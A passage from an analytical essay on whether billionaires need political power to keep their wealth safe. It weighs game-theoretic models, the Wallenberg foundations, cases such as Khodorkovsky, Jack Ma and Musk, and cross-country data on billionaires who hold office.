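| After the votes needed rise to four | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Diermeier and colleagues present their model as a challenge to the common belief that more vetoes make property safer, and they cite North and Weingast among the sources of that belief. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In England, the new veto belonged to Parliament, where many owners had representatives, so a plan to rob one of them needed approval from people who feared the same treatment. In the model, the harmful veto belongs to a single owner, Owner 1, who can then stop caring about the others. The veto makes him richer but can make other owners poorer.

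Something like the model's first round happened in England in the 1680s. The Crown gave many boroughs new charters, which allowed it to shut its Whig opponents out of politics. These boroughs then returned 104 members of Parliament, only one of them a Whig. Between 1686 and 1688 James II turned on his own supporters, and they joined the Whigs to depose him. They recognized the danger to themselves later than Owners 1 and 2 do in the model.

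In the model, an exceptionally large fortune is poorly protected. Owner 4, who starts as the richest of the five, loses everything in two of the example's three possible final divisions and half his wealth in the other. More generally, unless every change needs unanimous consent, an owner without a veto can keep his wealth only if at least one other owner has exactly as much. Real fortunes need not match so precisely, but if one man is far richer than everyone else, the others may not see his loss as a warning.

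The result also depends on the owners' patience. With ten units to divide, the proof requires owners to value income in the next round at more than about 92 percent of income in this one. People who doubt that they will survive a war or a financial crisis may take the bribe. The model also leaves out production, so taking property does not shrink the total by discouraging work or investment.

### Who upholds the law

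The main objection to the case for impersonal law is that somebody has to make the ruler obey it. North and Weingast write that Parliament "represented wealth holders", and that the changes after 1688 greatly increased these people's control over the government. They also think the Crown would very likely have defeated Parliament if it had commanded a standing army. English owners therefore made their property safe by taking political power as a group, partly through force, and Winters could cite England as support for his own theory. He could also cite the taxes behind the government's loans, since Parliament paid much of the interest from excise, customs and coal duties, which ordinary buyers helped to pay, to people rich enough to lend.

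The objection shows that law does not enforce itself, but it does not follow that each owner needs power of his own. A merchant who lent through the Bank of England did not need a seat in Parliament, because the government could hardly cheat him without cheating the other subscribers, some of whom had many political allies. In Britain, Quakers and the Rothschilds built fortunes while the law still kept them out of Parliament, and in some countries today no billionaire has ever sought office.

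Shared protection of property fails if everyone relies on others to provide it. The model avoids this problem because each protecting group is only just large enough to block a change, so a single refusal would let the change through. But in a country with thousands of rich people, any one of them could reasonably leave the work to others.

The law may protect fortunes whose owners hold no power partly because people who are not rich also want it upheld. The Stuarts jailed opponents without charge and demanded excessive bail, so the limits that Parliament put on the Crown protected political liberty as well as property. A poor man with unpopular opinions also had reason to want independent judges. The Bank of England gave more people a stake in the government's honesty, because everyone who held its notes would have suffered if the government had defaulted. The value of notes in circulation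 grew from about £760,000 in the Bank's first two years to £4.7 million around 1730.

Winters's claim that the rich need power as a group is therefore too strong as a general rule. They need enough people with political power to want the rules kept, and those people may be other property owners, judges, or voters with modest savings. But depending on them is risky, particularly for an owner the public dislikes.

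### Secure title and heavy taxes

Impersonal law helps much more with property defence than with income defence. It forbids a king to seize bullion from the Tower, but it may still allow a legislature to raise the tax on large estates. After 1688, English owners had safer property but also paid new taxes to support the national debt.

Sweden's Wallenberg family has long lived with this combination. Patricia Industries' company history, *The Wallenberg family has been developing companies for over 150 years*, begins with a bank that André Oscar Wallenberg founded in 1856. In 1916 the family created a holding company, Investor, to own the bank's industrial shares, and the fifth generation is still active in it. By the 1970s the family's businesses made up 40 percent of the value of the Stockholm stock exchange, according to Wikipedia's *Wallenberg family*. The Social Democrats had been a strong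 force in Swedish politics since 1932, and the state taxed wealth, inheritances and capital gains. The family was so much richer than its neighbours that it looks like Owner 4, but it kept control of its companies.

The Wallenberg family kept control of its companies partly by giving shares to charitable foundations. Swedish charitable foundations paid no tax on their capital income, and an owner who transferred shares to one avoided inheritance and gift taxes. The foundations also kept together shares that heirs might have divided or sold. The family increased its control through dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others. The three largest Wallenberg Foundations own 23.3 percent of the capital of Investor, a holding company, and cast 50 percent of its votes.

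Investor in turn holds stakes in other companies, and this kind of pyramid further widens the gap between control and ownership. If Investor owned 20 percent of a manufacturer, the foundations' share of the manufacturer's capital would be less than 5 percent, but whoever controlled Investor would vote the whole 20 percent.

The Wallenberg family cannot take back what it gave to the foundations, which spend their income on grants, mainly for research. Navigare Ventures' *Our owners* puts these grants at more than 50 billion kronor since 1917, including 3.1 billion in 2025. Much of what the Wallenbergs preserved is therefore control, since the wealth belongs to foundations whose income the heirs cannot spend on themselves. An heir who wanted to be rich might see little difference between this arrangement and a tax, but it does preserve the control that an heir who wanted to run companies would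 value.

The Wallenbergs' history favours the case for law. The family has kept control of large companies for generations, including decades when socialists had great influence, without having to rule Sweden. Other owners could also use foundations and dual-class shares, so the family did not depend on a privilege granted to it by name. Its own explanation, in Wallenberg Foundations' *Operating in a long-term and committed manner for Sweden*, emphasises cash reserves and patient ownership. A business family could be expected to describe itself this way, but ample cash does help a firm survive a depression. However, a single successful family is limited evidence because it leaves out owners who lost their companies or left the country.

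Other facts support the view that large fortunes depend on politics. The family has included politicians and diplomats. Högfeldt (2003), in *The History and Politics of Corporate Ownership in Sweden*, argues that a few old families and banks kept control because of Social Democratic influence. Taxes on wealth, inheritance and capital gains locked money into established firms. The state also gave tax subsidies for retained profits and research, and worked with some firms on very large projects. On this account, the government benefited from leaving the old owners in place because their firms invested and the economy grew. This arrangement was closer to a bargain than to neutral law, and it favoured established firms over new ones. But the owners need not have held power over the government, since each side had something the other wanted.

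The later tax cuts are harder to classify. Henrekson (2020), in *The rise and decline of industrial foundations*, traces them from the tax reform of 1990–91. Sweden ended the wealth tax for controlling owners in 1997. In 2003 it exempted dividends and capital gains on listed shares for holding companies with at least 10 percent of a firm's votes or equity, and in 2004 it abolished inheritance and gift taxes. Owners have since relied more on holding shares directly, and the role of foundations is declining fast, which suggests tax was a large part of the foundations' appeal. The 1997 and 2003 rules applied to anyone who qualified, but only people with large stakes could qualify. Controlling owners may have won these rules through political influence, but a government that feared losing those owners to other countries might have adopted the same rules without lobbying.

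## The view that seeking political power puts a fortune at risk

On this view, where a ruler can jail a businessman who annoys him, an owner who spends money on politics raises the risk that his fortune will be seized. A rich man who funds parties or owns a television station could use them against the ruler. Even if he promises not to, he will still have the money and the station next year, so the ruler has reason to act against him early. Backing the ruler is also dangerous, because the ruler's opponents may form the next government and punish the owner for funding the campaign. Swedish owners who lobbied for lower taxes, by contrast, risked little beyond their lobbyists' fees.

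People who hold this view can distrust the courts and agree with Winters that property is unsafe in much of the world, but still deny that entering politics makes an owner's property safer.

### Why oligarchs may find no safe ruler

*Dictators and oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin 2009) models two oligarchs who must choose a ruler in a country with weak institutions. Each year, each oligarch either produces or uses his influence over courts and officials to rob the other. Suppose each gets 3 if both produce and 2 if both rob. If only one robs, he gets 4 and the producer gets 1. The table lists Oligarch 1's payoff first.

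| | Oligarch 2 robs | Oligarch 2 produces |
|---|---|---|
| Oligarch 1 robs | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Oligarch 1 produces | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If Oligarch 2 produces, Oligarch 1 gets 4 by robbing him and 3 by producing. If Oligarch 2 robs, Oligarch 1 gets 2 by robbing back and 1 by producing. Each gets more by robbing whatever the other does, so both rob and end up with 2, although each would have had 3 if both had produced.

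The two oligarchs could appoint a ruler to stop the robbery, which would cost the ruler, say, 0.5 a year. Guriev and Sonin call a ruler weak if either oligarch can remove him alone, and strong if he has enough popular support that both must turn against him to remove him.

A weak ruler cannot stop the robbery. If he tries, either oligarch can throw him out and rob the other, who is busy producing, for a gain of 1. To enforce the law and stay in office, the ruler would have to pay each of them 1 a year on top of the 0.5 that enforcement costs. He does better by letting them rob each other. But he also cannot take anything for himself, so each oligarch keeps his 2.

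A strong ruler enforces the law, which raises total income from 4 to 5.5 after costs. However, he needs only one oligarch's support, so he can satisfy one and take everything from the other. In Guriev and Sonin's 2007 draft, chance decides each year whether the ruler or one of the oligarchs makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer on how to divide the income. Suppose the ruler makes half the offers, each oligarch makes a quarter, and replacing a ruler costs nothing. When the ruler makes the offer, he picks an ally at random, gives him the 2 he could have had under a weak ruler, and leaves the other with nothing. When an oligarch makes the offer, he takes the whole 5.5, because his rival cannot block the deal alone and the ruler would get nothing if he lost office.

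An oligarch therefore has a 25% chance of getting 2, a 25% chance of getting 5.5, and a 50% chance of getting nothing. On average he gets 1.875 a year, less than the 2 he can count on under a weak ruler. The oligarchs choose the weak ruler and go on robbing each other, even though the strong one would make the country richer. Neither ruler can credibly promise to protect the oligarchs from each other and also from himself.

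The oligarchs' choice depends on the cost of enforcement and the strong ruler's share of the offers. If enforcement cost nothing, the two rulers would be equally good for them. If the strong ruler made 40 percent of the offers instead of half, each oligarch would average just over 2 and they would appoint him.

The oligarchs might then be unable to get rid of a strong ruler. If Oligarch 1 moves against him in the original example, the ruler can bribe Oligarch 2 to stay loyal. The ruler and Oligarch 2 can expect a combined 3.625 a year while the ruler remains, and Oligarch 2 would get only 2 under a weak successor, so the ruler can always offer a bribe that satisfies them both. Guriev and Sonin conclude that oligarchs will be especially wary of strong rulers in volatile economies, such as those that depend on oil, because they can replace a weak ruler when conditions change but cannot remove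 a strong one.

Guriev and Sonin had Russia in mind. By their account, most Russian oligarchs supported Vladimir Putin's bid for the presidency because he promised law and order, and he then became independent of them and expropriated several.

In the model, the strong ruler chooses his victim at random, so it does not show that political activity makes an oligarch a more likely target. Each oligarch's risk also depends on how many others there are and how many it takes to remove the ruler. If any two of twenty oligarchs could remove him, he could safely rob only one, but if it took all twenty, he could rob nineteen. In a June 2007 draft, Guriev and Sonin assumed that removing the ruler required every oligarch, and concluded that a larger group would be more likely to choose a weak ruler. By September they had changed the assumption and reached the opposite conclusion.

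They also leave out reputation, which could protect loyal oligarchs. Myerson (2019) argues that a successful leader needs a reputation for reliably rewarding his supporters, because otherwise nobody will help him win power. A ruler who robs his supporters will find it harder to recruit new ones, although this should worry him less once he has defeated his rivals.

A different model does explain why the most powerful man may be the victim. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) illustrates it with four men whose strengths are 3, 4, 5 and 10. They divide a prize in proportion to strength, and any group can expel the others if its combined strength is greater. The strongest man cannot beat the other three together, because their combined strength is 12. But he can beat any two of them, so if two helped him expel the third, he would then expel them too. None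 of the three weaker men can beat the other two, so they can trust one another, and they expel the strongest.

The example resembles the fall of Lavrentii Beria, the Soviet security chief, whose colleagues eliminated him after Stalin's death. If a fifth man with a strength of 20 joins the group, nobody expels anybody, and the man with 10 is safe. In this reading, Beria had been safer under Stalin because his colleagues could not remove him without upsetting a balance that also protected them.

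### Khodorkovsky, Berezovsky and Ma

Mikhail Khodorkovsky was one of the businessmen who "snapped up assets at knock-down prices" in the 1990s, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Supreme Court Upholds $50Bln Payment in Yukos Case* (2025). By 2003 his oil company, Yukos, had made him the richest man in Russia. He funded opposition parties and criticised official corruption in front of Putin. The police arrested him that October, and he spent ten years in prison. *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that the government bankrupted Yukos by 2006 with fines for alleged tax arrears and transferred its assets to the state oil company Rosneft.

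Former Yukos shareholders won an arbitration award of $50 billion in 2014. The Dutch Supreme Court overturned a ruling in their favour in 2021 (DW, *Dutch top court sides with Moscow against Yukos shareholders*, 2021), but it rejected Russia's final appeal on 17 October 2025. With interest, Russia now owes them more than $65 billion. OSW lists two tangible successes in collecting the debt, the sale of some Russian trademarks for €1.6 million and the seizure of a plot of land in London. None of the money will go to Khodorkovsky, who wrote in *On the ruling in the Netherlands* (2025) that he had ceased to be a shareholder in 2004.

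Boris Berezovsky was deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council in 1996 and 1997, later won a seat in parliament, and controlled the television channel ORT, which helped Putin win the presidency in 2000. He began criticising Putin within months and had left Russia for good by the end of the year. He gave up his stake in ORT and, in 2001, his interest in the oil company Sibneft. In London he sued his former associate Roman Abramovich for more than $5 billion, claiming that Abramovich had used the threat of seizure to make him sell cheaply.

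Berezovsky lost his case against Abramovich in 2012. The judge found that he had never owned part of Sibneft, and that Abramovich had been paying him for political protection, with a final payment of $1.3 billion in 2001. If she was right, much of what Berezovsky lost was income from his political influence, which legal title to property could not have protected.

Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, held no office. On 24 October 2020 he told a financial conference in Shanghai that regulators were stifling innovation. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was due to list its shares on 5 November at a value of more than $300 billion. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day. In 2021 the government fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Ma gave up control of Ant in January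 2023, and that July the company offered to buy back shares at a valuation of about $79 billion, three-quarters less than in 2020.

Ma kept his shares, however, and nobody prosecuted him. In February 2025 he attended a meeting that Xi Jinping held with business leaders. His speech may not have been the main reason for the losses. Ant arranged an enormous volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books. On 2 November regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Those rules would have made Ant less valuable even if Ma had said nothing.

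### Musk's break with Trump

Elon Musk quarrelled with a president in a country where courts can restrain the government. Until May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal agencies and jobs. In June he attacked Donald Trump's spending bill, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX, his rocket company, would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) warned that losing the contracts at once could leave critical gaps in national security. *What did Musk get from Trump?* (thatnoisytrump.com, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Tesla, his car company, lost about $152 billion in market value in a day.

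Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam* put SpaceX's federal contracts at roughly $22 billion. On 9 June an official asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies to list the value of each contract and any other company that could do the work, according to Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reported that officials decided most of the contracts were too important to cancel. A year later, SpaceX's stock market listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire, according to IBTimes UK's *The Self-Made Myth* (2026).

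Musk lost influence for a time. Trump withdrew the nomination of Jared Isaacman, a Musk ally, to run NASA, though he nominated Isaacman again that November. The spending bill also ended a tax credit for electric car buyers, but Congress was already planning this before the quarrel. Musk did not lose his freedom, his companies or most of his contracts.

American law only partly explains this. The law would have made it very difficult for Trump to take Musk's shares, and nobody tried. But the government can usually end a contract it no longer wants if it compensates the supplier, so the law did not oblige it to keep buying from SpaceX. The government kept buying mainly because it had no good substitute. A contractor with several competitors might have lost the work after the same quarrel.

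Musk later returned to Trump's side, and in October 2026 Trump gave him a National Medal of Science. Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk back in the spotlight, but politics dims the awe* reports that he had spent at least $276 million on Republican campaigns before that year's midterm elections. It suggests that the spending may be an investment, since SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year from NASA and the Pentagon and Tesla needs permission to put driverless cars on the road. $276 million is less than 0.03 percent of a trillion-dollar fortune, so as insurance it would pay for itself if it lowered his chance of losing everything that year by 0.03 percentage points.

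### Whether political players lose more often than other owners

Famous cases are a poor guide to how much political activity endangers a fortune. Suppose a country has 20 rich men who are active in politics and 200 who are not, and over ten years the state ruins 5 of the first group and 50 of the second. The risk is 25 percent for both groups, but foreign newspapers would cover all 5 ruined men in the first group and few of the 50 in the second. They would also write little about the 15 politically active men who kept their money.

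A fairer test would start with a list of players drawn up before anyone knew who would fall. Berezovsky supplied one in 1996, when he told the Financial Times that he and six other bankers controlled half of Russia's economy. Guriev and Sonin report that one of the seven lost influence before Putin took office, and that by 2007 two more were in exile and another had gone to prison. Three of the remaining six were therefore exiled or imprisoned within about seven years, a risk of roughly 10 percent a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a 10 percent yearly risk of losing an asset would reduce its value to a third of what it would be worth if it were safe.

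Six men are too few to settle the question, and the estimate counts exile and prison as losing a fortune. It also lacks a comparison with equally rich Russians who stayed out of politics. One member of the group, Vladimir Potanin, was first deputy prime minister in 1996 and 1997 and remained among the richest people in Russia.

China provides some evidence that owners who stay quiet can also lose their fortunes. In July 2021 the government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. The founders of the largest tutoring firms lost most of their wealth, although they had not challenged anyone in power. Ma's speech made him the best-known casualty of the campaign against private companies, but staying silent would not have protected him if he had owned a tutoring company.

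### Too much power or too little

Winters could reply that all four men had enough power to annoy a ruler but too little to stop him. Khodorkovsky had influence but no authority over the police or the courts. Berezovsky held a government post, but a president could dismiss him at will. Ma held no government post, and Musk had already left the government when Trump threatened his contracts.

This reply is compatible with the view that seeking power is dangerous. The risk of seizure may rise as an owner becomes politically important and fall only when he comes close to controlling the state. If so, an owner who seeks safety through power must first become less safe, and most owners will never get past that stage.

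Owners with no political importance may be in danger too. *The Dynamics of Property Rights in Modern Autocracies* (Cao and Lagunoff, 2020) models an autocrat who acts for an elite and can take private property from everyone outside it. In a country like that, an owner needs to belong to the elite without looking like a rival to its leader.

Sibneft's case suggests that loyalty mattered more than power in Russia. Like Yukos, Sibneft was privatized cheaply in the 1990s, and in 2003 the two companies were about to merge. Abramovich, who controlled Sibneft, was also governor of Chukotka in the far north-east, and he stayed on good terms with Putin. In 2005 the state gas company Gazprom paid about $13 billion for nearly three-quarters of Sibneft.

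The state gained control of both men's oil companies, but Abramovich received a fortune for his and Khodorkovsky went to prison. According to OSW, the state attacked Yukos both to transfer its assets to Rosneft and to punish Khodorkovsky for his politics. The former shareholders have long argued that the Kremlin wanted to silence him (AP, 2025). The sale of Sibneft suggests that the state wanted more control of the oil industry in any case, and that politics influenced how it treated the owners. Holding office did not harm Abramovich, because he held it with the president's approval.

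### Leaving, hiding and keeping quiet

Staying out of politics is the cheapest alternative. It should work against a ruler who seizes property to weaken his rivals, because an owner who stays quiet isn't a rival. It offers much less protection from a ruler who needs money or wants a particular oilfield for a friend. Owners may also be unable to stay neutral, because a ruler can ask prominent businessmen for donations or public praise and treat a refusal as opposition.

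Leaving can save an owner even when his assets have to stay behind. Leonid Nevzlin, Khodorkovsky's business partner, left for Israel in 2003 and avoided prison. He still controls GML, the holding company that represents the former Yukos shareholders, but the oil wells stayed in Russia. Leaving was easier for billionaires who moved out of California before its vote on a wealth tax, because they could keep their shares.

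An owner of fixed assets can sell them before he leaves, but probably for much less than they are worth to someone the ruler trusts. Suppose an owner who has fallen out of favour faces a seizure hazard of 20 percent a year, while a friend of the ruler faces 1 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a mine that yields y a year is worth 4y to the owner and 16.7y to the friend. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, but the owner has few possible buyers and little time, so the price is likely to be close to 4y. He would then lose most of the mine's value, and a court would have trouble calling it theft because the sale looks voluntary.

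Concealment has a similar limit. A foreign shell company can hide who owns a factory, but the ruler can seize the building without knowing the owner's name. The owner would then have to come forward to claim compensation, and a judge might ask why he had hidden his ownership. Concealment is more useful for bank deposits, since a ruler cannot take an account he doesn't know about.

Owners with most of their wealth in the ground have more reason to seek a ruler's favour than owners with mobile wealth, because they cannot move it out of reach. The warning against politics is therefore most useful to people who can put their money elsewhere. A mine owner may know that politics is dangerous and still judge that he would be in greater danger without a patron. Ukrainian data on office-holding and asset mobility are relevant to whether owners of immobile assets do seek political protection more often.

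## Where billionaires hold political office

If rich people take power mainly to protect their money, they should hold office most often where the law protects them least. Most earlier research on this covered one country at a time. *Billionaire Politicians* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2023) covers the political careers of 2,072 billionaires in 74 countries.

The study covers the billionaires on Forbes magazine's 2017 list and the offices they held or sought up to the end of 2020. It counts presidents, governors, mayors, legislators, cabinet members and ambassadors, as well as anyone who tried for such a post and failed. Michael Bloomberg counts because he was mayor of New York, and Tom Steyer because he ran for president. Warren Buffett does not, although he advised Arnold Schwarzenegger's campaign for governor of California. Donating to a party or owning a newspaper does not count either,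 so the study leaves out most of what rich people do to gain political influence.

A total of 242 of the billionaires, or 11.7 percent, had held or sought office. The rate was about 29 percent in autocracies and about 5 percent in democracies. Only eight of the 242 never obtained a post, and six of those eight were Americans. The table shows ten of the twenty places with the most billionaires.

| Country or territory | Billionaires | Held or sought office | Rate |
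|---|---|---|---|
| China | 319 | 116 | 36.4% |
| Hong Kong | 68 | 21 | 30.9% |
| Russia | 94 | 20 | 21.3% |
| Singapore | 26 | 5 | 19.2% |
| Switzerland | 41 | 4 | 9.8% |
| India | 105 | 7 | 6.7% |
| United States | 569 | 21 | 3.7% |
| Turkey | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Japan | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Australia | 32 | 0 | 0% |

The protection view predicts the difference between autocracies and democracies, but among these twenty places almost all of that difference comes from the top four rows. In the other sixteen, about 4 percent of billionaires (53 of 1,278) had held or sought office. Turkey fits the prediction badly. Its government took over hundreds of companies after a failed coup in 2016, yet its billionaires went into politics less often than Switzerland's.

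Even the American rate is high by ordinary standards. Krcmaric and colleagues compare it with a survey of Americans in law, business, education and activism, the fields that produce most politicians. Fewer than 4 percent of those who had considered running for office ran. The rate for American billionaires is nearly as high, even though it includes those who never considered running. Since few American billionaires fear confiscation, some evidently go into politics because they want to and can afford it.

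### Two explanations for the difference

Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that billionaires need protection more in autocracies. Where elections are unfair and the press is compliant, a politician can break his promises with little consequence, so a billionaire who funds one may get nothing in return. Holding office also lets a billionaire show loyalty, and they cite Khodorkovsky's fall as a warning to those who don't. In China, a seat in an assembly may bring the Communist Party's approval and useful contacts.

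Their other explanation is that billionaires in democracies have easier ways to get what they want, such as funding candidates or getting to know politicians. Holding office takes up their time and reduces their privacy. In Good Authority's *Trump is filling his cabinet with billionaires. We're not surprised* (2024), Krcmaric and Nelson add the trouble of disclosing assets and putting them into blind trusts, which someone else manages so that the owner cannot favour his own holdings.

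Both explanations predict that more billionaires hold office in autocracies, so the totals cannot show which is right. Suppose that in a democracy, holding office would save an owner $10 million a year and cost him $6 million in time and trouble, while donating would save him $9 million and cost $1 million. He would gain $4 million from holding office and $8 million from donating, so he donates.

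In an autocracy where the threat is much greater, office would save him $50 million and donations $20 million, so at the same costs he would take office. But he would also take office in an autocracy where the threat was no greater than before and donations protected him less. If donations saved him only $3 million, they would leave him $2 million better off after costs, while office would leave him $4 million better off. An outsider would see a billionaire entering parliament in both autocracies, although his fortune is in unusual danger only in the first.

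To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know how much danger each billionaire faced and what he could have achieved without office. *Billionaire Politicians* has some of this information, as it identifies a stake in a media company for about 12 percent of the billionaires. If billionaires in democracies use media ownership as a substitute for office, those who own media should run less often than those who don't. That test would be imperfect, because a television station also helps its owner win elections, as Berlusconi's stations helped him.

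Protection may also be a motive outside autocracies. Krcmaric and Nelson suspect that it mattered to some of the billionaires who joined Donald Trump's second administration, whose companies stood to gain or lose from taxes, tariffs and regulation, but they say they don't yet know. These appointments came after the period the study covers, so the American rate of 3.7 percent is probably out of date.

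### Seats without power

China accounts for 116 of the 242 cases, and nearly all of its billionaire politicians sat in either the National People's Congress, which is the legislature, or the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government. Krcmaric and colleagues acknowledge that members of these bodies usually do little more than approve what the party leadership has already decided. Almost half of the billionaires in the count therefore held offices that gave them hardly any political power.

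The party also has reasons of its own for offering these seats. The Diplomat's *China's Two Sessions* (2023) describes how the CPPCC changed after Mao's death, when the leadership wanted investment from Chinese communities abroad. New rules in 1983 limited Communist Party members to 40 percent of the seats and created a group of seats for people from Hong Kong and Macao, whose elites the party wanted on its side before it took over the two territories. China's rate may therefore be high more because the party wanted to recruit rich people than because they were looking for protection.

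A seat might still protect its holder, because a local official who wants a bribe may leave a company alone if its owner has friends in Beijing. But the party gives this protection and can withdraw it, much as Suharto could in Indonesia. The Chinese figures are therefore better evidence that owners in an autocracy need a patron than that they need political power themselves.

Without China, the worldwide rate falls from 11.7 to 7.2 percent. Russia's rate is still far above that of any large democracy, and some of its billionaires held posts with real authority, as Abramovich did when he governed Chukotka.

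### Fortunes that grew in office

Some billionaires may owe their fortunes to politics. Krcmaric and colleagues tried to exclude them by leaving out 37 people who had held office before they became rich, such as Pyotr Aven, a Russian minister who later joined Alfa Bank. Forbes already excludes rulers and royal families whose wealth is inseparable from their position.

These exclusions don't remove the problem. According to a footnote, *Billionaire Politicians* includes people who were very rich before they entered politics, even if they were not yet billionaires. A man who entered parliament with $100 million and left with $1 billion would therefore count as a billionaire who went into politics.

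This can inflate the rate considerably. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 owners with $100 million each take office. If 20 percent of the office-holders and 10 percent of the others become billionaires, the Forbes list will contain 20 office-holders and 90 others. About 18 percent of the people on the list will have held office, compared with 10 percent of the original group. Krcmaric and colleagues cite studies of China, Russia and Thailand which suggest that office can make people richer. If this happens more in autocracies, it would widen the gap between 29 and 5 percent even if owners everywhere were equally keen to enter politics.

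A list of current billionaires also omits anyone who took office and then lost their fortune, so counting the officeholders on it cannot show whether holding office made fortunes safer on average.

### Hong Kong and Singapore

Krcmaric and colleagues ranked the twenty places by an index of how democratic their elections are, which does not measure how safe property is. Hong Kong and Singapore score low on elections but inherited English common law, and companies from across Asia rely on their courts to settle commercial disputes. Academia.sg's *What to make of Singapore's high "crony capitalism" ranking* describes Singapore as a favoured place for rich foreigners to keep their money, partly because it offers tax breaks and secrecy. Presumably they would not keep it there if they expected the government to take it. If weak property rights drove billionaires into office, both places should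 have low rates, but theirs are among the four highest in the table.

Corruption doesn't explain the rates well either. The economists Sutirtha Bagchi and Jan Svejnar used four Forbes lists from 1987 to 2002 to estimate how much billionaire wealth came from political connections. According to IDEA's *Miliardari vs lide*, they found no such wealth in Hong Kong or Singapore, or in Sweden or Switzerland. The Economist's index of crony capitalism ranks Singapore high, but it counts fortunes in industries that depend heavily on the state, whether or not the owner had political help.

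Hong Kong's political system was designed with business interests in mind. *Political Connections and Firm Performance*, a study of companies in the city, reports that business elites made up 70 percent of the committee that drafted the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution. Beijing also gives the city's tycoons seats in national institutions. The Standard's *Cheng Chi-kong among a number of property developers rep to join CPPCC* lists members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference from several of the largest property companies, including Victor Li of CK Asset and Peter Lee of Henderson Land.

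Beijing expects something in return for these seats. McGregor reports in *China's capture of Hong Kong's elite has failed to win popular favor* that during the 2019 protests, Chinese officials summoned tycoons and pro-China politicians to Shenzhen and demanded that they "stand up" to the protesters. Other tycoons sat on the Election Committee, which helps decide who governs the city. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong elections* reports that before one election, Beijing's office in Hong Kong told them to spend at least two hours talking to people in the street, and someone recorded attendance. Billionaires who hand out leaflets on Beijing's instructions seem to serve the government more than they control it.

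The protection view can accommodate Hong Kong in two ways. Many of the city's tycoons have large investments in mainland China, where Hong Kong's courts cannot help them, so they may want friends in Beijing to protect those investments. They may also be practising income defence at home. The Hong Kong government owns nearly all the land and leases it out, so a property developer with secure title can still lose a fortune if the government changes how much land it releases. Both explanations are plausible, and researchers could test the first by checking whether tycoons with more mainland property are more likely to hold seats.

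Singapore's rate is based on only five billionaires out of 26. If each had the same 5 percent chance of entering politics as billionaires in democracies, the probability of five or more doing so would be less than 1 percent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. At least one Singaporean billionaire was an ambassador, a job with prestige but little authority over the state. A government that likes to appoint businessmen could produce a rate like Singapore's even if none of them felt threatened.

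Excluding China, Hong Kong and Singapore, Russia is the only one of the twenty places where more than 10 percent of billionaires had held or sought office. Some places with very few billionaires, such as Macao and Tanzania, have very high rates, but one person can completely change the figure there.

### When a businessman runs for governor

Comparing regions within one country avoids some of these difficulties, because the regions share a national government and most of their laws. In *Businessman Candidates*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Zhuravskaya (2010) compared elections for governor across Russian regions to study why a businessman would run for office himself when he could pay a politician.

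Whether a businessman runs for office can depend on whether voters can hold a governor to his promises. Suppose a favourable licence is worth $10 million to a businessman. If voters can't punish the governor for granting it, he can demand a share, say $5 million. The businessman can pay, or become governor himself and keep the whole $10 million. He will run if the campaign and the time away from his company cost him less than $5 million.

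In a region where newspapers expose corrupt deals and voters punish them, a governor who sold a licence to a businessman would endanger his career. A businessman who became governor and awarded himself the licence would run the same risk. Businessmen there get few favours, whether they try to buy them or hold office themselves, so they have little reason to run.

The Russian elections fit this account. Gehlbach and colleagues found that businessmen ran in regions where the press was less free and the government less open. All the regions were in Russia, so national differences between democracy and autocracy cannot explain the result. The office they sought also carried real authority, unlike a seat in the CPPCC.

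The number of businessmen who run for office is an unreliable guide to how much they have at stake. In an earlier version of the argument, Gehlbach and Sonin linked businessman candidates to intense competition for the profits from political favours. But the published study finds that, among regions with weak institutions, professional politicians crowd businessmen out where office is especially lucrative.

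The regional evidence supports the idea that weak institutions draw owners into office, but raises a doubt about one of Krcmaric and colleagues' explanations. They think billionaires in democracies stay out of office because they can get their way more easily by other means. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, businessmen stay out where officials answer to voters because favours are hard to get at all. If the model is right, having few billionaires in office is a sign that the rich have less control over policy, but it may only mean that their control is harder to see if Krcmaric and colleagues are right.

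A weak press might also attract businessmen because favourable coverage is easier to buy where newspapers are poor and dependent, which may make running cheaper. Most candidates for governor were much less rich than the people on the Forbes list. The licence in the example is a gain, whereas the protection view concerns avoiding losses. But a governor who can award himself a licence can usually also stop a rival from seizing his factory, so a businessman might run for either reason.

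## Whether office and connections protect wealth or help take more

Political position can make an owner richer by protecting an asset or by increasing its income. In the formula V = y/(r + h), V is the asset's value, y is its income, r is the discount rate and h is the yearly chance that he loses it. Protection lowers h, while state contracts, cheap loans or other people's property can raise y. At a discount rate of 5 percent, cutting h from 1 percent to zero raises the asset's value by a fifth, as does a 20 percent rise in income, so the owner may not care which he gets. But if the courts later make his property safe, he will no longer need political protection, while the extra income will be as attractive as before.

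Company accounts often don't show whether political office protects an owner's wealth or helps him take more. If officials stop demanding bribes from a factory owner who has joined a legislature, his profits rise, and an outsider might conclude that he has won a favour. Revenue is a somewhat better guide, because ending the bribes raises his profit but not his sales.

### Seats as insurance in China

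The best evidence of protection comes from China. In *Participatory autocracy*, a 2015 thesis, the political scientist Yue Hou asked why private entrepreneurs want seats in local legislatures that most scholars consider weak. She argues that a seat shows local officials that its holder can report them to their superiors, so those who might otherwise demand bribes or invent a tax leave him alone.

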